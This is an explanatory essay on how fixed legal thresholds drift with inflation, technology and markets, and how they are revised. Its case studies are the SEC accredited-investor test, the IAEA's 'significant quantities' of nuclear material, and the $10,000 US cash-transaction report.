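# How fixed regulatory thresholds are revised as technology and markets change

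## Why thresholds go out of date and how they can be revised

A threshold is a number above or below which a legal duty applies. For example, whether a theft is a felony or a misdemeanor depends on the value of the stolen goods, and whether the federal labor board will hear a dispute at a shop depends on the shop's annual sales. Other thresholds are set in physical units, such as kilograms of plutonium, or in arithmetic operations, as in some recent laws on artificial intelligence. Legislators or regulators choose the number to suit conditions at the time. As prices, technology and markets change, a fixed number comes to cover different people, or a different level of danger, than they intended. Recalibration means changing the number, or the way of measuring it, to fit the new conditions.

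### Why laws use numbers

The economic case for numerical thresholds comes from comparing rules with standards. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards by whoever judges the act. A rule on water pollution might list the forbidden substances, while a standard might forbid "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide later which substances qualify. Rules cost more to write because somebody has to do the studies and choose a safe level in advance, but they cost less to obey and enforce because a dry cleaner or an inspector need only consult the list. The cost of writing a rule is incurred once and the savings recur with every use, so rules suit conduct that happens often.

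A numerical threshold also applies equally to everyone on the same side of it. Schauer and Zeckhauser point out in *Regulation by generalization* that a 15-year-old cannot get around the minimum driving age by proving to be more responsible than a typical 20-year-old. This equal treatment produces the wrong result in some individual cases. For a short time the US Supreme Court treated that as a constitutional defect. In 1973 it struck down a Connecticut rule that classed students as non-residents for their whole degree if they had an out-of-state address in the year before enrolling, and gave them no chance to show that they had really moved. Two years later the Court abandoned the doctrine, because virtually all legislation classifies imprecisely.

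Much of the imprecision comes from proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the risk behind a rule. Carrying cash across the US border is legal, but a traveller with more than $10,000 must report it, because people who carry large sums are more likely than others to be laundering money or trafficking drugs. A cutoff like this works poorly when the proxy is only weakly linked to the risk.

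That link can be hard to check. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, lets "accredited investors" buy into private offerings that lack the protections of registration. An individual can qualify with a net worth above $1 million, not counting the home, or with an income above $200,000. Wealth is a proxy for financial sophistication and the ability to bear a loss. In a 2023 review, the SEC's staff conceded that they had too little information about investors' sophistication to judge how well the proxy works, according to a summary by the law-firm blog Cooley PubCo (2023). *Exploring Accredited Investors and Private Market Securities Ownership* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2025) later used a survey of 6,392 people and found that accredited investors had better financial literacy, numeracy and knowledge of mutual funds than everyone else. The proxy is therefore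 somewhat informative, but an average difference between two groups is a poor guide to the people near the threshold, whose status a new threshold would change.

Kolber argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that legal actors often draw lines with little or none of the information they would need to fit the line to the law's goals. A threshold can therefore be wrong from the day it is set, which is a different problem from going out of date.

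### How a fixed number drifts

Drift is a change in what a threshold covers, or in the risk it represents, while its text stays the same. Political scientists use the term more broadly. Galvin and Hacker's *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (2019) applies it to any policy whose outcomes change because nobody updated its rules for new circumstances. Drift in numerical thresholds has monetary, technological and market causes.

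Inflation lowers the real value of thresholds set in dollars. Virginia's legislature set the felony theft threshold at $200 in 1980 and first moved to raise it in 2018, according to Marginal Revolution's *Legal Money Illusion* (2018). In between, inflation turned more petty thefts into felonies each year. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which oversees union elections and unfair-practice complaints, had a 1959 threshold for department stores of $500,000 in annual sales. Meltzer and LaLonde calculated in *Inflation and the NLRB* that by 1978 this sum was worth only $225,000 in 1959 money, so the smallest store within the board's reach was less than half its former size. The NLRB's *Jurisdictional Standards* still set the threshold for retailers at $500,000.

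Meltzer and LaLonde could not say how many extra cases inflation had brought, because that depends on how many firms are just under the threshold, and because unions often find very small firms not worth the expense of organising. But they could show that firms with nine or fewer employees accounted for 28.2 percent of the board's disputes in 1978, up from 19.9 percent in 1965.

Technology changes how much harm a given quantity can do, even when the quantity is physical and unaffected by inflation. Kaplow mentions a pollutant that regulators restrict only because it damages a newly introduced crop strain, so the same discharge now causes harm that it didn't before. Whether the threshold still matches the harm is an open question for the "significant quantities" of nuclear material that international inspectors have used since the 1970s. It is also open for thresholds on training compute,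 the total number of operations used to train an AI model, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Technology can also make a quantity safer, so a threshold can become too strict as well as too lax.

Market changes can alter how many people or firms exceed a fixed threshold. In 1983, 1.8 percent of US households met the financial tests for accredited investors; in 2022, 18.5 percent did. The SEC's staff attributed most of the growth to inflation and estimated that the 2022 figure would have been 6.5 percent if the thresholds had been adjusted for it. The remaining growth, about five percentage points, reflects real changes in what households earn and own, and it occurred even though a 2011 amendment made the wealth test stricter by excluding the home. One such change is that much retirement saving has moved from professionally managed pension funds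 into accounts that individuals manage themselves, which helps bring people above the $1 million threshold. Some of those people have little investing experience, so the shift may also have made wealth a weaker proxy for financial sophistication.

Whether drift makes a law stricter or looser depends on whether the law's burden falls above or below the threshold. Inflation made theft law harsher and extended the labor board's reach, but it loosened the accredited-investor rule, because investors above that threshold lose the protection of registration.

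### Six ways to revise a threshold

The methods differ most in what happens when nobody does anything.

| Method | Who acts | What triggers a change | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New legislation | The legislature | Enough votes to amend the statute | The old number stays |
| Delegated power to amend | An agency or minister whom the legislature has authorised | The agency's own judgment, often after public comment | The old number stays |
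| Scheduled review | The body with the duty to review | A date in the calendar | The old number stays, even after a completed review |
| Indexation | An official who does the arithmetic | Movement in a published series, such as consumer prices | The number changes by formula |
| Relative threshold | An official who measures the field | Growth or decline among the other actors | The cutoff moves with the field |
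| Designation power | An authority with power over individual cases | A finding about a particular firm or product | The number alone settles who has the duty |

New legislation is the slowest of these methods in ordinary times, and sometimes legislators prefer it that way. In 1959 Congress forbade the NLRB to decline disputes that met the dollar thresholds then in force, because some members feared that certain states would act against unions if the board withdrew. The board could then no longer raise its own thresholds, even to keep up with inflation, which did not come up in the debates.

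An agency with delegated power to revise a threshold can do so without a legislative vote, but it doesn't have to. The SEC wrote the accredited-investor definition and has substantively amended it four times since 1982, without ever adjusting the income and wealth figures for inflation. In 2020 it asked the public about a one-time adjustment, received mixed comments and left the figures unchanged. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, used the same kind of power in its 2025 rule, *Adjusting and Indexing Certain Regulatory Thresholds*, to raise a set of its own thresholds to make up for past inflation and tie them to an index from then on.

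Scheduled review is a legal duty to reconsider a threshold at set intervals, without a duty to change it. The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires the SEC to review the accredited-investor definition every four years. According to the legal news site JD Supra, staff reports in 2015 and 2019 recommended indexing the figures. The 2023 report made no recommendations, and the figures have not changed. The reviews have still been useful. One of them provided the household counts above and the staff's estimate that about 30 percent of households will qualify by 2032 if the figures stay the same.

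Indexation adjusts a threshold automatically in line with a published series, so each revision no longer needs a separate decision. Under Colorado Statutes' *Dollar amounts adjusted for inflation* (2026), certain sums rise with inflation every five years from July 2029, rounded to the nearest dollar. Someone must still choose the series, the interval and the starting point, and the starting point matters a lot. In 2022 an SEC advisory committee on small business recommended leaving the accredited-investor figures unchanged and considering indexation from then on. That would stop further erosion by inflation but make four decades of past erosion permanent. The FDIC's catch-up adjustment avoided making past erosion permanent.

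A relative threshold compares an actor with others, for instance by market share or by distance from the largest AI model. A law might cover the ten biggest firms in an industry, whatever their size. Such a law never needs updating as the industry grows, but it will always cover ten firms, however safe the industry becomes. A firm also cannot tell from its own books whether it is covered, so it loses some of the advance guidance that makes rules easy to follow.

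A designation power lets an authority regulate or exempt a particular firm or product regardless of whether it meets the threshold. This restores, in a few cases, the individual judgment that fixed thresholds are meant to avoid. Schauer and Zeckhauser trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought that justice required a way out for people whom a general rule wrongly covers. To use the power, the authority needs good information about firms that may not have to report to it, particularly those below the threshold. A law can combine this power with any of the other methods.

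### Changing the number or changing the metric

The SEC's 2011 amendment kept the $1 million threshold but changed what counts towards it. Anyone with $1.2 million, half of it in their home, no longer qualified. Changing what a threshold measures can affect who qualifies as much as changing the number.

Regulators can fix some faults in a threshold only by changing what it measures. Commenters have long complained that the accredited-investor tests exclude people who understand finance but are not rich. Lowering the dollar figures would admit some of them along with many novices, and raising the figures would shut more of them out. In 2020 the SEC instead added certain professional certifications as a separate way to qualify. In September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for comments on adding a purpose-built exam and more credentials, such as an accountant's license. The announcement contained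 no proposal to change the dollar figures.

Estimates of how many people qualify also depend on whether they count individuals or households. Carman and colleagues found that 12.6 percent of individuals qualified in early 2024, well below the 18.5 percent of households in the earlier report, though the timing and survey questions also differed. A household of four people who each earn $75,000 can be counted as qualifying because their combined income is $300,000, even though none of them qualifies individually.

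### What a revision can hold constant

Updating a threshold can mean preserving its real value, the level of risk at the threshold, or the share of actors above it. These goals can lead to very different thresholds, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a law requires a safety license from any company whose fleet of cargo drones is worth more than $100,000. When the law passes, that sum buys enough drones to lift one tonne, the load at which legislators think a crash becomes a serious danger to the public. One company in ten exceeds the threshold. Twenty years later, consumer prices have doubled, but drones have become so much cheaper that $50,000 buys enough to lift a tonne. Companies have also grown, and the largest tenth own fleets worth more than $600,000.

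The legislature would have to raise the threshold to $200,000 to preserve its real value, cut it to $50,000 to keep the risk at the threshold the same, or raise it to $600,000 to keep the same share of companies above it. Updating the threshold can therefore mean raising or lowering it, depending on what the legislature wants to preserve. If the legislature does nothing, a company right at the threshold can lift two tonnes without a license, even though the threshold has lost half its real value.

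The right answer depends on what the law is for. If the aim is to catch every fleet that could do serious damage, the threshold should be $50,000, though it might be better to change the metric and write "one tonne" into the law. If the constraint is the number of inspectors, coverage matters more, but the legislature should then look at the number of companies covered rather than the percentage, because a tenth of a larger industry means more inspections.

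If the SEC had fully adjusted its accredited-investor thresholds for inflation, for example, 6.5 percent of households would still have qualified in 2022, more than three times the 1.8 percent that qualified in 1983. To return to the 1983 share, the SEC would have had to raise the thresholds by much more than inflation. The rule was meant to address the risk that people can't judge private investments, and neither calculation establishes how much money now indicates that a person can.

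## Nuclear significant quantities: numbers unchanged since the 1970s

For more than thirty years, critics have argued that the "significant quantities" international nuclear inspectors use are too high. The figures are in kilograms, so inflation does not affect them, and the dispute is about advances in technology.

The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, under which they keep accounts of their nuclear material and let inspectors check them. The model safeguards agreement gives the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful uses. The IAEA needed numbers for both phrases to decide how often to inspect a plant and how large a discrepancy in its accounts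 should cause alarm.

### What the numbers are and where they came from

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figures include an allowance for unavoidable processing losses. Each figure also has a timeliness goal, the period within which inspectors should detect that the material is missing.

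| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month, or three months in irradiated fuel |
| Low enriched uranium (below 20 percent) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

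Enrichment plants concentrate the isotope uranium-235. At 20 percent enrichment, the significant quantity drops by two thirds and the deadline shortens from a year to a month, so 20 percent is itself a threshold.

The model agreement left its key terms undefined, and the IAEA asked a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, to define them. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group worked on the problem for several years and in 1977 proposed values for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the acceptable rate of false alarms. The group described these values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on that basis.

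The kilogram figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were older still. According to Cochran and Paine's *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995), the IAEA took them from a 1967 United Nations document. The figures reflect what experts in the 1960s thought about a country making its first weapon.

The figures are guidelines and appear in neither the treaty nor the model agreement, so changing them would not require any country to sign anything, which makes it more surprising that they have stayed the same for so long.

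### How the numbers drive inspections

The significant quantity is a performance target for inspectors. At each facility, they aim to check enough to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, and to visit often enough to rule out a sudden removal during that period. A country with a smaller amount under safeguards, such as 3 kg of plutonium, must still account for it.

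The timeliness goals correspond roughly to the IAEA's estimates of how long a prepared country would need to turn diverted material into weapon components. Cochran finds the match poor for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, where the estimates run from days to a few weeks but the goal is a month. He thinks even a month is too short for inspectors to report to the IAEA's governing board, the board to go to the UN Security Council and diplomacy to have any effect. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

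The IAEA also uses the significant quantity as a unit of account. Its *Nuclear Verification* reports 226,116 significant quantities under safeguards in 2021. If the agency halved the amount of plutonium in a significant quantity, the plutonium part of that total would double even though the amount of plutonium under safeguards had not changed.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, estimates that cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would also require inspections about twice as often. He says that the IAEA is chronically underfunded and that this makes any change politically charged.

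### The proposal for an eightfold cut

In August 1994, after German police had seized smuggled nuclear material thought to come from Russia, Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, wrote to Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA. They asked the agency to lower the significant quantity for plutonium and uranium-233 from 8 kg to 1 kg, and for highly enriched uranium from 25 kg to 3 kg of uranium-235.

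Cochran and Paine mainly argued that the old figures rested on outdated assumptions about who might build a weapon. The IAEA had assumed a beginner and had set aside more advanced methods as special cases available only to the established nuclear powers. Cochran and Paine replied that those powers had known the methods since around 1950 and that much of the knowledge had since become public. Safeguards also apply to technologically sophisticated countries such as Japan and Germany, so they concluded that the figures should assume a capable country.

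They also thought a well-designed system would set the detection target well below even an accurate estimate of the material in one weapon, because a country could take smaller amounts from several places. For the same reason, they objected to raising the target to allow for processing losses, much of which a country could recover.

Cochran and Paine also cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which applied its strictest security and accounting rules to anyone holding 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the American rule determines how heavily a company must guard its own material, at its own expense, whereas the IAEA's figure concerns what visiting inspectors must be able to detect. Moore likewise attributes the US Department of Energy's lower plutonium figure, 4 kg, to different assumptions about the adversary.

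The IAEA gave two different replies, both of which Cochran and Paine reprint. In one, its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that its estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said. "They set the benchmarks." The members preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. Kyd estimated that the $68 million a year then spent on inspections could easily double if the IAEA had to account for cumulative losses at the lower levels.

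Three weeks later the head of the safeguards department, Bruno Pellaud, replied formally that the IAEA had reviewed the figures repeatedly. Each time, it had considered the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had found too little reason to change them. He added that inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount, including amounts below 8 kg. The agency was studying the effects of new values as part of a wider reform, which it would take to its board in March 1995. The 2022 edition of the glossary still uses the figures that Cochran and Paine criticised.

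Pellaud lists cost among the reasons for keeping the figure. Cost is not part of the published definition, because the amount of material a country needs for a weapon does not depend on the IAEA's budget. The significant quantity has in effect been partly a technical estimate and partly a decision about what inspections IAEA members will pay for.

Outside experts mostly favoured some reduction, though not necessarily to 1 kg. The physicist Richard Garwin, a longtime government adviser, thought the plutonium figure should fall to 4 kg, and perhaps somewhat lower. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory supported lowering it if economically feasible. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, disagreed vehemently. He said expert designers could manage with less material, but it was not clear that terrorists could. He thought announcing a lower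 standard would be a mistake. His objection doesn't fully address the proposal, because the IAEA's figures concern governments rather than terrorists.

The nuclear industry questioned the NRDC's motives. An official of the American subsidiary of British Nuclear Fuels, whose business included extracting plutonium from used fuel, told the *New York Times* that the NRDC's hidden agenda was to shut that business down. The official said companies would have to refit factories and vehicles with new instruments, at ruinous expense, although no material had ever been diverted from a safeguarded site. Cochran was open about his view that the world would be better off without weapon-usable material in commerce. That view may explain why he raised the issue, but it does not affect whether 8 kg was the right number.

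The argument resurfaced in 2021, when the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group, called the figures "dangerously obsolete". Its director, Henry Sokolski, wanted the IAEA to cut them by more than half and at least double the frequency of inspections. In Al Jazeera's *Iran nuclear deal*, the IAEA's head of media defended the agency's inspections, but not the accuracy of the figures, by replying that its methods could already detect the diversion of less than one significant quantity.

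### Why a lower number would be hard to meet

Whether inspectors can detect such small losses depends on the kind of facility. In a store of finished fuel assemblies, they can count the items. Losses are much harder to detect in a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. The plutonium moves through the plant as liquid and powder, and some of it sticks to equipment or ends up in waste. Inspectors have to compare measurements of what went in, what came out and what remains. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is almost never exactly zero.

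Suppose a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures that flow with 1 percent uncertainty. The standard deviation of its annual balance is then 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the inspectors want a false alarm in no more than 5 percent of years, they must set the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A loss would have to be twice as large, about 263 kg, to have a 95 percent chance of setting off that alarm. If one significant quantity (8 kg) were missing, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent.

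In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this kind of calculation for Japan's large Rokkasho plant. His result was 246 kg, more than thirty significant quantities, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman 2005). Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that the IAEA's expected measurement uncertainty for reprocessing plants was still 1 percent in 2001.

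The gap would widen if the IAEA lowered the significant quantity and changed nothing else. For the same 8-tonne plant, the table gives the measurement uncertainty at which inspectors could detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95 percent probability, for yearly and for weekly material balances.

| Significant quantity | Uncertainty needed, annual balance | Uncertainty needed, weekly balance |
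|---|---|---|
| 8 kg (current) | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| 4 kg (Garwin's upper figure) | 0.015% | 0.8% |
| 1 kg (Cochran and Paine) | 0.004% | 0.2% |

With annual balances, measurements would have to become about 33 times as precise to meet the present goal and more than 250 times as precise to meet the one Cochran and Paine proposed. Weekly balances help a great deal, because only about 154 kg of plutonium passes through the plant between balances. An uncertainty of 1 percent would then be low enough to detect a sudden loss of 8 kg, but not one of 4 kg. This is optimistic because the calculation ignores errors in measuring the plutonium still inside the equipment at the start and end of each week.

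Cochran and Paine gave an example of how a stricter figure would affect a smaller plant. Each year, 15 kg of plutonium gets stuck in a fuel factory's equipment, and the operator can measure it to within 10 percent. After five years the uncertainty is 7.5 kg, close to the present significant quantity, and inspectors become seriously concerned. With a figure of 1 kg, they would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out in the first year. Cochran and Paine favored the change because it would prevent four more years of growing uncertainty, though it would also mean four extra shutdowns for the operator.

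A dispute at a real fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, was more expensive. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for there, according to Lyman. The operator believed it was residue in the equipment, but the instruments measuring the residue had an uncertainty of about 15 percent, or 10 kg. The IAEA could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity and asked the operator to open the equipment. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. It then spent $100 million removing and replacing equipment, and took until late 1996 to bring the discrepancy below 10 kg. If a goal of 8 kg was this hard to enforce, a lower one would have produced more such disputes without helping to settle them.

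### Adding surveillance and faster accounts

The usual answer to Miller's calculation is that inspectors do not rely on annual balances alone. One remedy is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator estimates the plant's contents every week or so while it is running. A full physical inventory takes about a week, so the plant cannot stop for one that often. The method therefore depends on instruments that measure plutonium inside working equipment.

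In 2001 the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and European inspectors described near-real-time accounting there as fully operational. In 2005 the operator disclosed that solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium had leaked from a broken pipe. The accounting staff noticed the first sign of trouble before the plant's safety indicators showed it, but this was eight months after the leak began. The goal at Thorp was to detect a loss of 8 kg within one month. The operator later explained that its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time.

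Cameras and seals add protection because they can show that nobody has opened a container or used an unexpected route out of a building, even when measurements are imprecise. Japan's government relied on this argument when critics pointed to discrepancies in its accounts. CNIC's *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks by a Tokyo group critical of nuclear power, responds that material balances remain the core of IAEA safeguards. Cochran and Paine doubt that surveillance can ensure detection when the plant's operators have carefully planned the diversion.

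Rokkasho was the most ambitious attempt to combine all these methods. Lyman noted in 2005 that he had seen no statement in any report on its safeguards that they could meet the IAEA's goals, and that the agency had to share a laboratory with the plant's operator. His evidence is too old to establish how well current instruments perform, but it does show that designers struggled to reach the 8 kg goal even though they knew it from the start.

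The IAEA has changed its practice without changing the significant quantity. For a time it used a looser target for large plants, based on what measurements at each facility could realistically detect. By 1991, its revised inspection criteria no longer included that target. Lyman accepts that the IAEA may have dropped it to raise standards, but suspects that the change also hid an embarrassing weakness. The IAEA can now also allow itself more time to detect a diversion in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, complained that the guidelines still required inspectors to meet minimum quantity and timeliness goals but that the IAEA's annual safeguards report no longer gave the results (FDD, 2017).

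### A rule that the Board did tighten

In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors revised another rule about small amounts of nuclear material, the "small quantities protocol". Since 1974 the IAEA had offered this addition to a country's safeguards agreement if the country's holdings were below set limits and it had no nuclear material in a facility. The protocol suspended most of the safeguards measures in the agreement, according to an IAEA text reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

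Under the original text, a country could own small amounts of material without reporting them, according to UN News' *UN atomic watchdog strengthens safeguards against diversion of nuclear material*. The country could skip reports and inspections only if it was below the limits, but the IAEA needed those reports and inspections to find out whether it was.

In its safeguards report for 2003, the IAEA first noted the protocol's deficiencies, according to VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre on disarmament. In May 2005 its director general took the matter to the Board, which agreed in June that the protocol was a weakness in the safeguards system. The IAEA (2005) described two options. The Board could stop approving protocols and call on countries to give up the ones they had, or it could rewrite the standard text and ask existing holders to adopt it. In early September the agency held a seminar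 to answer members' technical, legal and financial questions, and later that month the Board chose to rewrite the text.

The Board tightened the rule by changing the requirements that apply below the quantity limits, without lowering the limits themselves. A country with the revised protocol must give the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material and tell it about plans for a nuclear facility, and the IAEA has the right to inspect. A country that already has a facility, or plans one, no longer qualifies for the protocol.

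The Board could impose the new text on future applicants but could not rewrite agreements already in force. When it acted, 76 countries had protocols in force (IAEA, 2005). Amending or ending a protocol required that country's agreement, and the IAEA could only ask and offer help. By June 2020, 63 countries had the revised text and 31 still had the original, according to Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center (核物質管理センター, 2022).

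The IAEA has since put some pressure on countries that keep the original text. Every year it states whether the nuclear material in each country has remained in peaceful use, and it no longer draws that conclusion for these countries. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that there were 15 of them at the end of 2024. Bolivia, Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone had switched during the year, and Saudi Arabia had given up its protocol. A later IAEA list (2025), covering the twelve months to June 2025, adds Cyprus, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia, which suggests that about a dozen countries still had the original text in mid-2025. In June 2026 the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna was still urging the remaining countries to change.

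More than twenty years after the Board's decision, the reform is nearly complete. One drawback of protecting existing agreements was that Saudi Arabia kept its protocol until 2024, even though Sokolski counted it among the countries whose leaders had publicly suggested that they might acquire nuclear weapons.

### Sound numbers, cost or consensus

There is only a weak case that the significant quantities have lasted because they are sound. The IAEA's spokesman conceded in 1994 that they were too high, and the agency's later replies have mostly concerned cost or the quality of inspections. The IAEA does have some excuse for keeping them, because there is no obvious replacement. Critics did not agree on one. Garwin's upper figure for plutonium was four times that of Cochran and Paine, and the right figure depends on how capable a country the IAEA should assume.

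The need for agreement among countries explains part of the delay. The Board prefers to act by consensus, and Kyd's remark about who sets the benchmarks suggests that the agency's staff would not change the figures without the Board's support. But revising the small quantities protocol required a further step that new significant quantities would not. After the Board acted, dozens of governments had to consent individually, and most eventually did.

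The two changes differ more in who bears the burden. The revised protocol meant paperwork and occasional inspections for countries with hardly any nuclear material. Lower significant quantities would mean more inspections for the IAEA's members to fund, and more measurements and shutdowns for countries with large nuclear industries. NPPP (2016), a university research project on proliferation, says long-discussed improvements in safeguards have not been adopted because of industry opposition to intrusive inspections, concerns about sovereignty, and cost. NPPP campaigns against the expansion of plutonium recycling, but its account fits what Kyd and the industry said in 1994.

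Cost is therefore the best-supported explanation, though it would be a better reason for keeping a modest inspection target than for keeping an old estimate of the danger. The IAEA could publish an up-to-date estimate of how much material a capable country would need for a weapon, alongside the smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect at each type of plant. Members could then see the gap and decide how much to spend on closing it.

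## Cash reports and merger filings: one dollar threshold frozen, one indexed

Since the 1970s, banks in the United States have had to report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and companies planning a merger above a certain dollar value have had to notify the antitrust authorities in advance. The Treasury has never changed the $10,000 threshold. In 2000, Congress more than tripled the merger threshold and tied it to national income, so it now changes every year without a vote.

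### The $10,000 cash report

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because criminals were using banks more. The Act left the Treasury Secretary to set the dollar threshold for cash reports by regulation. In 1972, after taking public comments, the Treasury chose $10,000, according to the federal appeals court ruling *Novedades y Servicios, Inc. v. FinCEN* (9th Cir. 2026). When a customer's cash deposits or withdrawals exceed that sum in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report giving the customer's name, address, Social Security number and occupation. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau whose database police and prosecutors can search.

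The official consumer price index averaged 41.8 in 1972 and 304.7 in 2023, so prices rose about 7.3-fold. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the 2023 equivalent of the original threshold at $72,880. *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025), by the law firm McGuireWoods, gives a rough 2025 figure of nearly $80,000, but it measures inflation from 1970, two years before the threshold existed.

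Banks and other firms filed 12.9 million reports in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in fiscal year 2023. Over the ten years to 2023 they filed 167 million. GAO calculates that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in each of those years. Inflation is only one reason for the growth. Congress and the Treasury required more kinds of business to file, and since 1987 firms have had to add up a customer's transactions over the day. Software now catches combinations that a teller would miss. The spread of card payments has probably held the total down.

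### Few reports are read, and size is a weak guide to which

Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4 percent of the decade's reports through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also download the data into their own systems. Including those systems, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3 percent of the decade's reports in 2023. These figures can overstate or understate how many reports agencies read, because a user can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, and an investigator can read a summary on the search screen without the system counting it.

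Reports of large transactions are only modestly more useful to investigators than reports of small ones, so a higher threshold would be a poor way to screen out useless reports. In 2023 agencies opened about 3.4 percent of the reports above $50,000 and 2.2 percent of those below. The type of business mattered more. Agencies opened nearly 10 percent of recent reports from money services businesses, which cash checks and transfer money, compared with less than 3 percent of those from banks and credit unions. For reports involving gas stations, the rate was only 1.5 percent.

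This suggests that exempting more low-risk businesses could remove unread reports more precisely than raising the dollar threshold. Officials from three federal investigative agencies told GAO they supported wider exemptions. Banks can already exempt some customers, but large banks mostly find the exemption paperwork more expensive than filing, and many customers of smaller banks do not qualify. GAO recommended in 2024 that FinCEN reduce unused reports by widening exemptions or raising the threshold, after analyzing which reports go unread, and FinCEN agreed.

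The cost of a report is also disputed. FinCEN's estimates work out to about $3.40 each. Some banks agreed, but others told GAO that staff reviews and corrections bring the cost to between $10 and $81. At the 2023 volume, the total would be about $71 million a year on FinCEN's figures and $1.7 billion at the banks' highest estimate. Lawmakers who wrote to FinCEN in June 2026 put the total annual cost of complying with the Bank Secrecy Act at $59 billion, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Even at $81 each, cash reports would account for only about 3 percent of that, so a higher threshold would save banks money but leave most of their compliance costs in place.

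### What investigators and banks want

In a GAO survey, an estimated 91 percent of law enforcement agencies considered cash reports important to their work, and 76 percent thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. About half thought a lower one would help. Investigators naturally want more reports because they do not pay for them, but they also have a substantive argument. To avoid a report, criminals must break up their deposits, which is itself a crime, called structuring. Banks must report structuring separately as suspicious activity, and they filed more than 500,000 such reports in 2023. With a threshold of $73,000, somebody could deposit $60,000 in drug money without triggering a cash report or needing to structure the deposit.

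An estimated 64 percent of agencies said they could have worked about as efficiently without cash reports by using suspicious activity reports on matters other than structuring (splitting cash transactions to stay below the reporting threshold). An estimated 60 percent said the same of suspicious activity reports on structuring, but those reports would not exist without a cash threshold.

There is limited evidence on the outcomes of cash reports. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) told GAO that about 35 of its cases a year originated from them. Investigators more often use the reports to find accounts and associates in existing cases. The IRS reports a 98 percent conviction rate in cases that used bank filings between fiscal years 2023 and 2025, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*. But that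 figure also covers suspicious activity reports, and it doesn't show how many of the cases would have failed without the filings.

Banks and credit unions want to file fewer reports but disagree on the threshold. Of the 13 that GAO interviewed, six suggested a minimum threshold between $15,000 and $30,000, and two suggested at least $100,000. Seven said that replacing cash reports entirely with suspicious activity reports would ease their burden most. Privacy advocates object to a large government database of lawful transactions. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in a 2026 comment for using inflation as the benchmark for raising every Bank Secrecy Act threshold.

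Inflation is a reasonable benchmark if the aim is to report transactions as large, in real terms, as those of 1972. But the Act has a narrower aim, to produce reports that are "highly useful" to investigators. People also pay for fewer things in cash now, so a $10,000 cash deposit may be more unusual than its lower real value suggests. The case for a higher threshold therefore rests more on how few of the reports are used than on inflation.

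### A power the Treasury has not used

The Treasury could raise the bank threshold by issuing a new regulation. FinCEN studied possible changes in 2004 and asked users of the reports about the issue in 2019, but did not change the threshold either time. A law that took effect in January 2021 required the Treasury to review the threshold and report to Congress within a year. By July 2024 the report was two and a half years late, and FinCEN officials blamed competing priorities.

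In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, for a higher threshold. She said the Treasury might act, though a related rule proposal did not include the change (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

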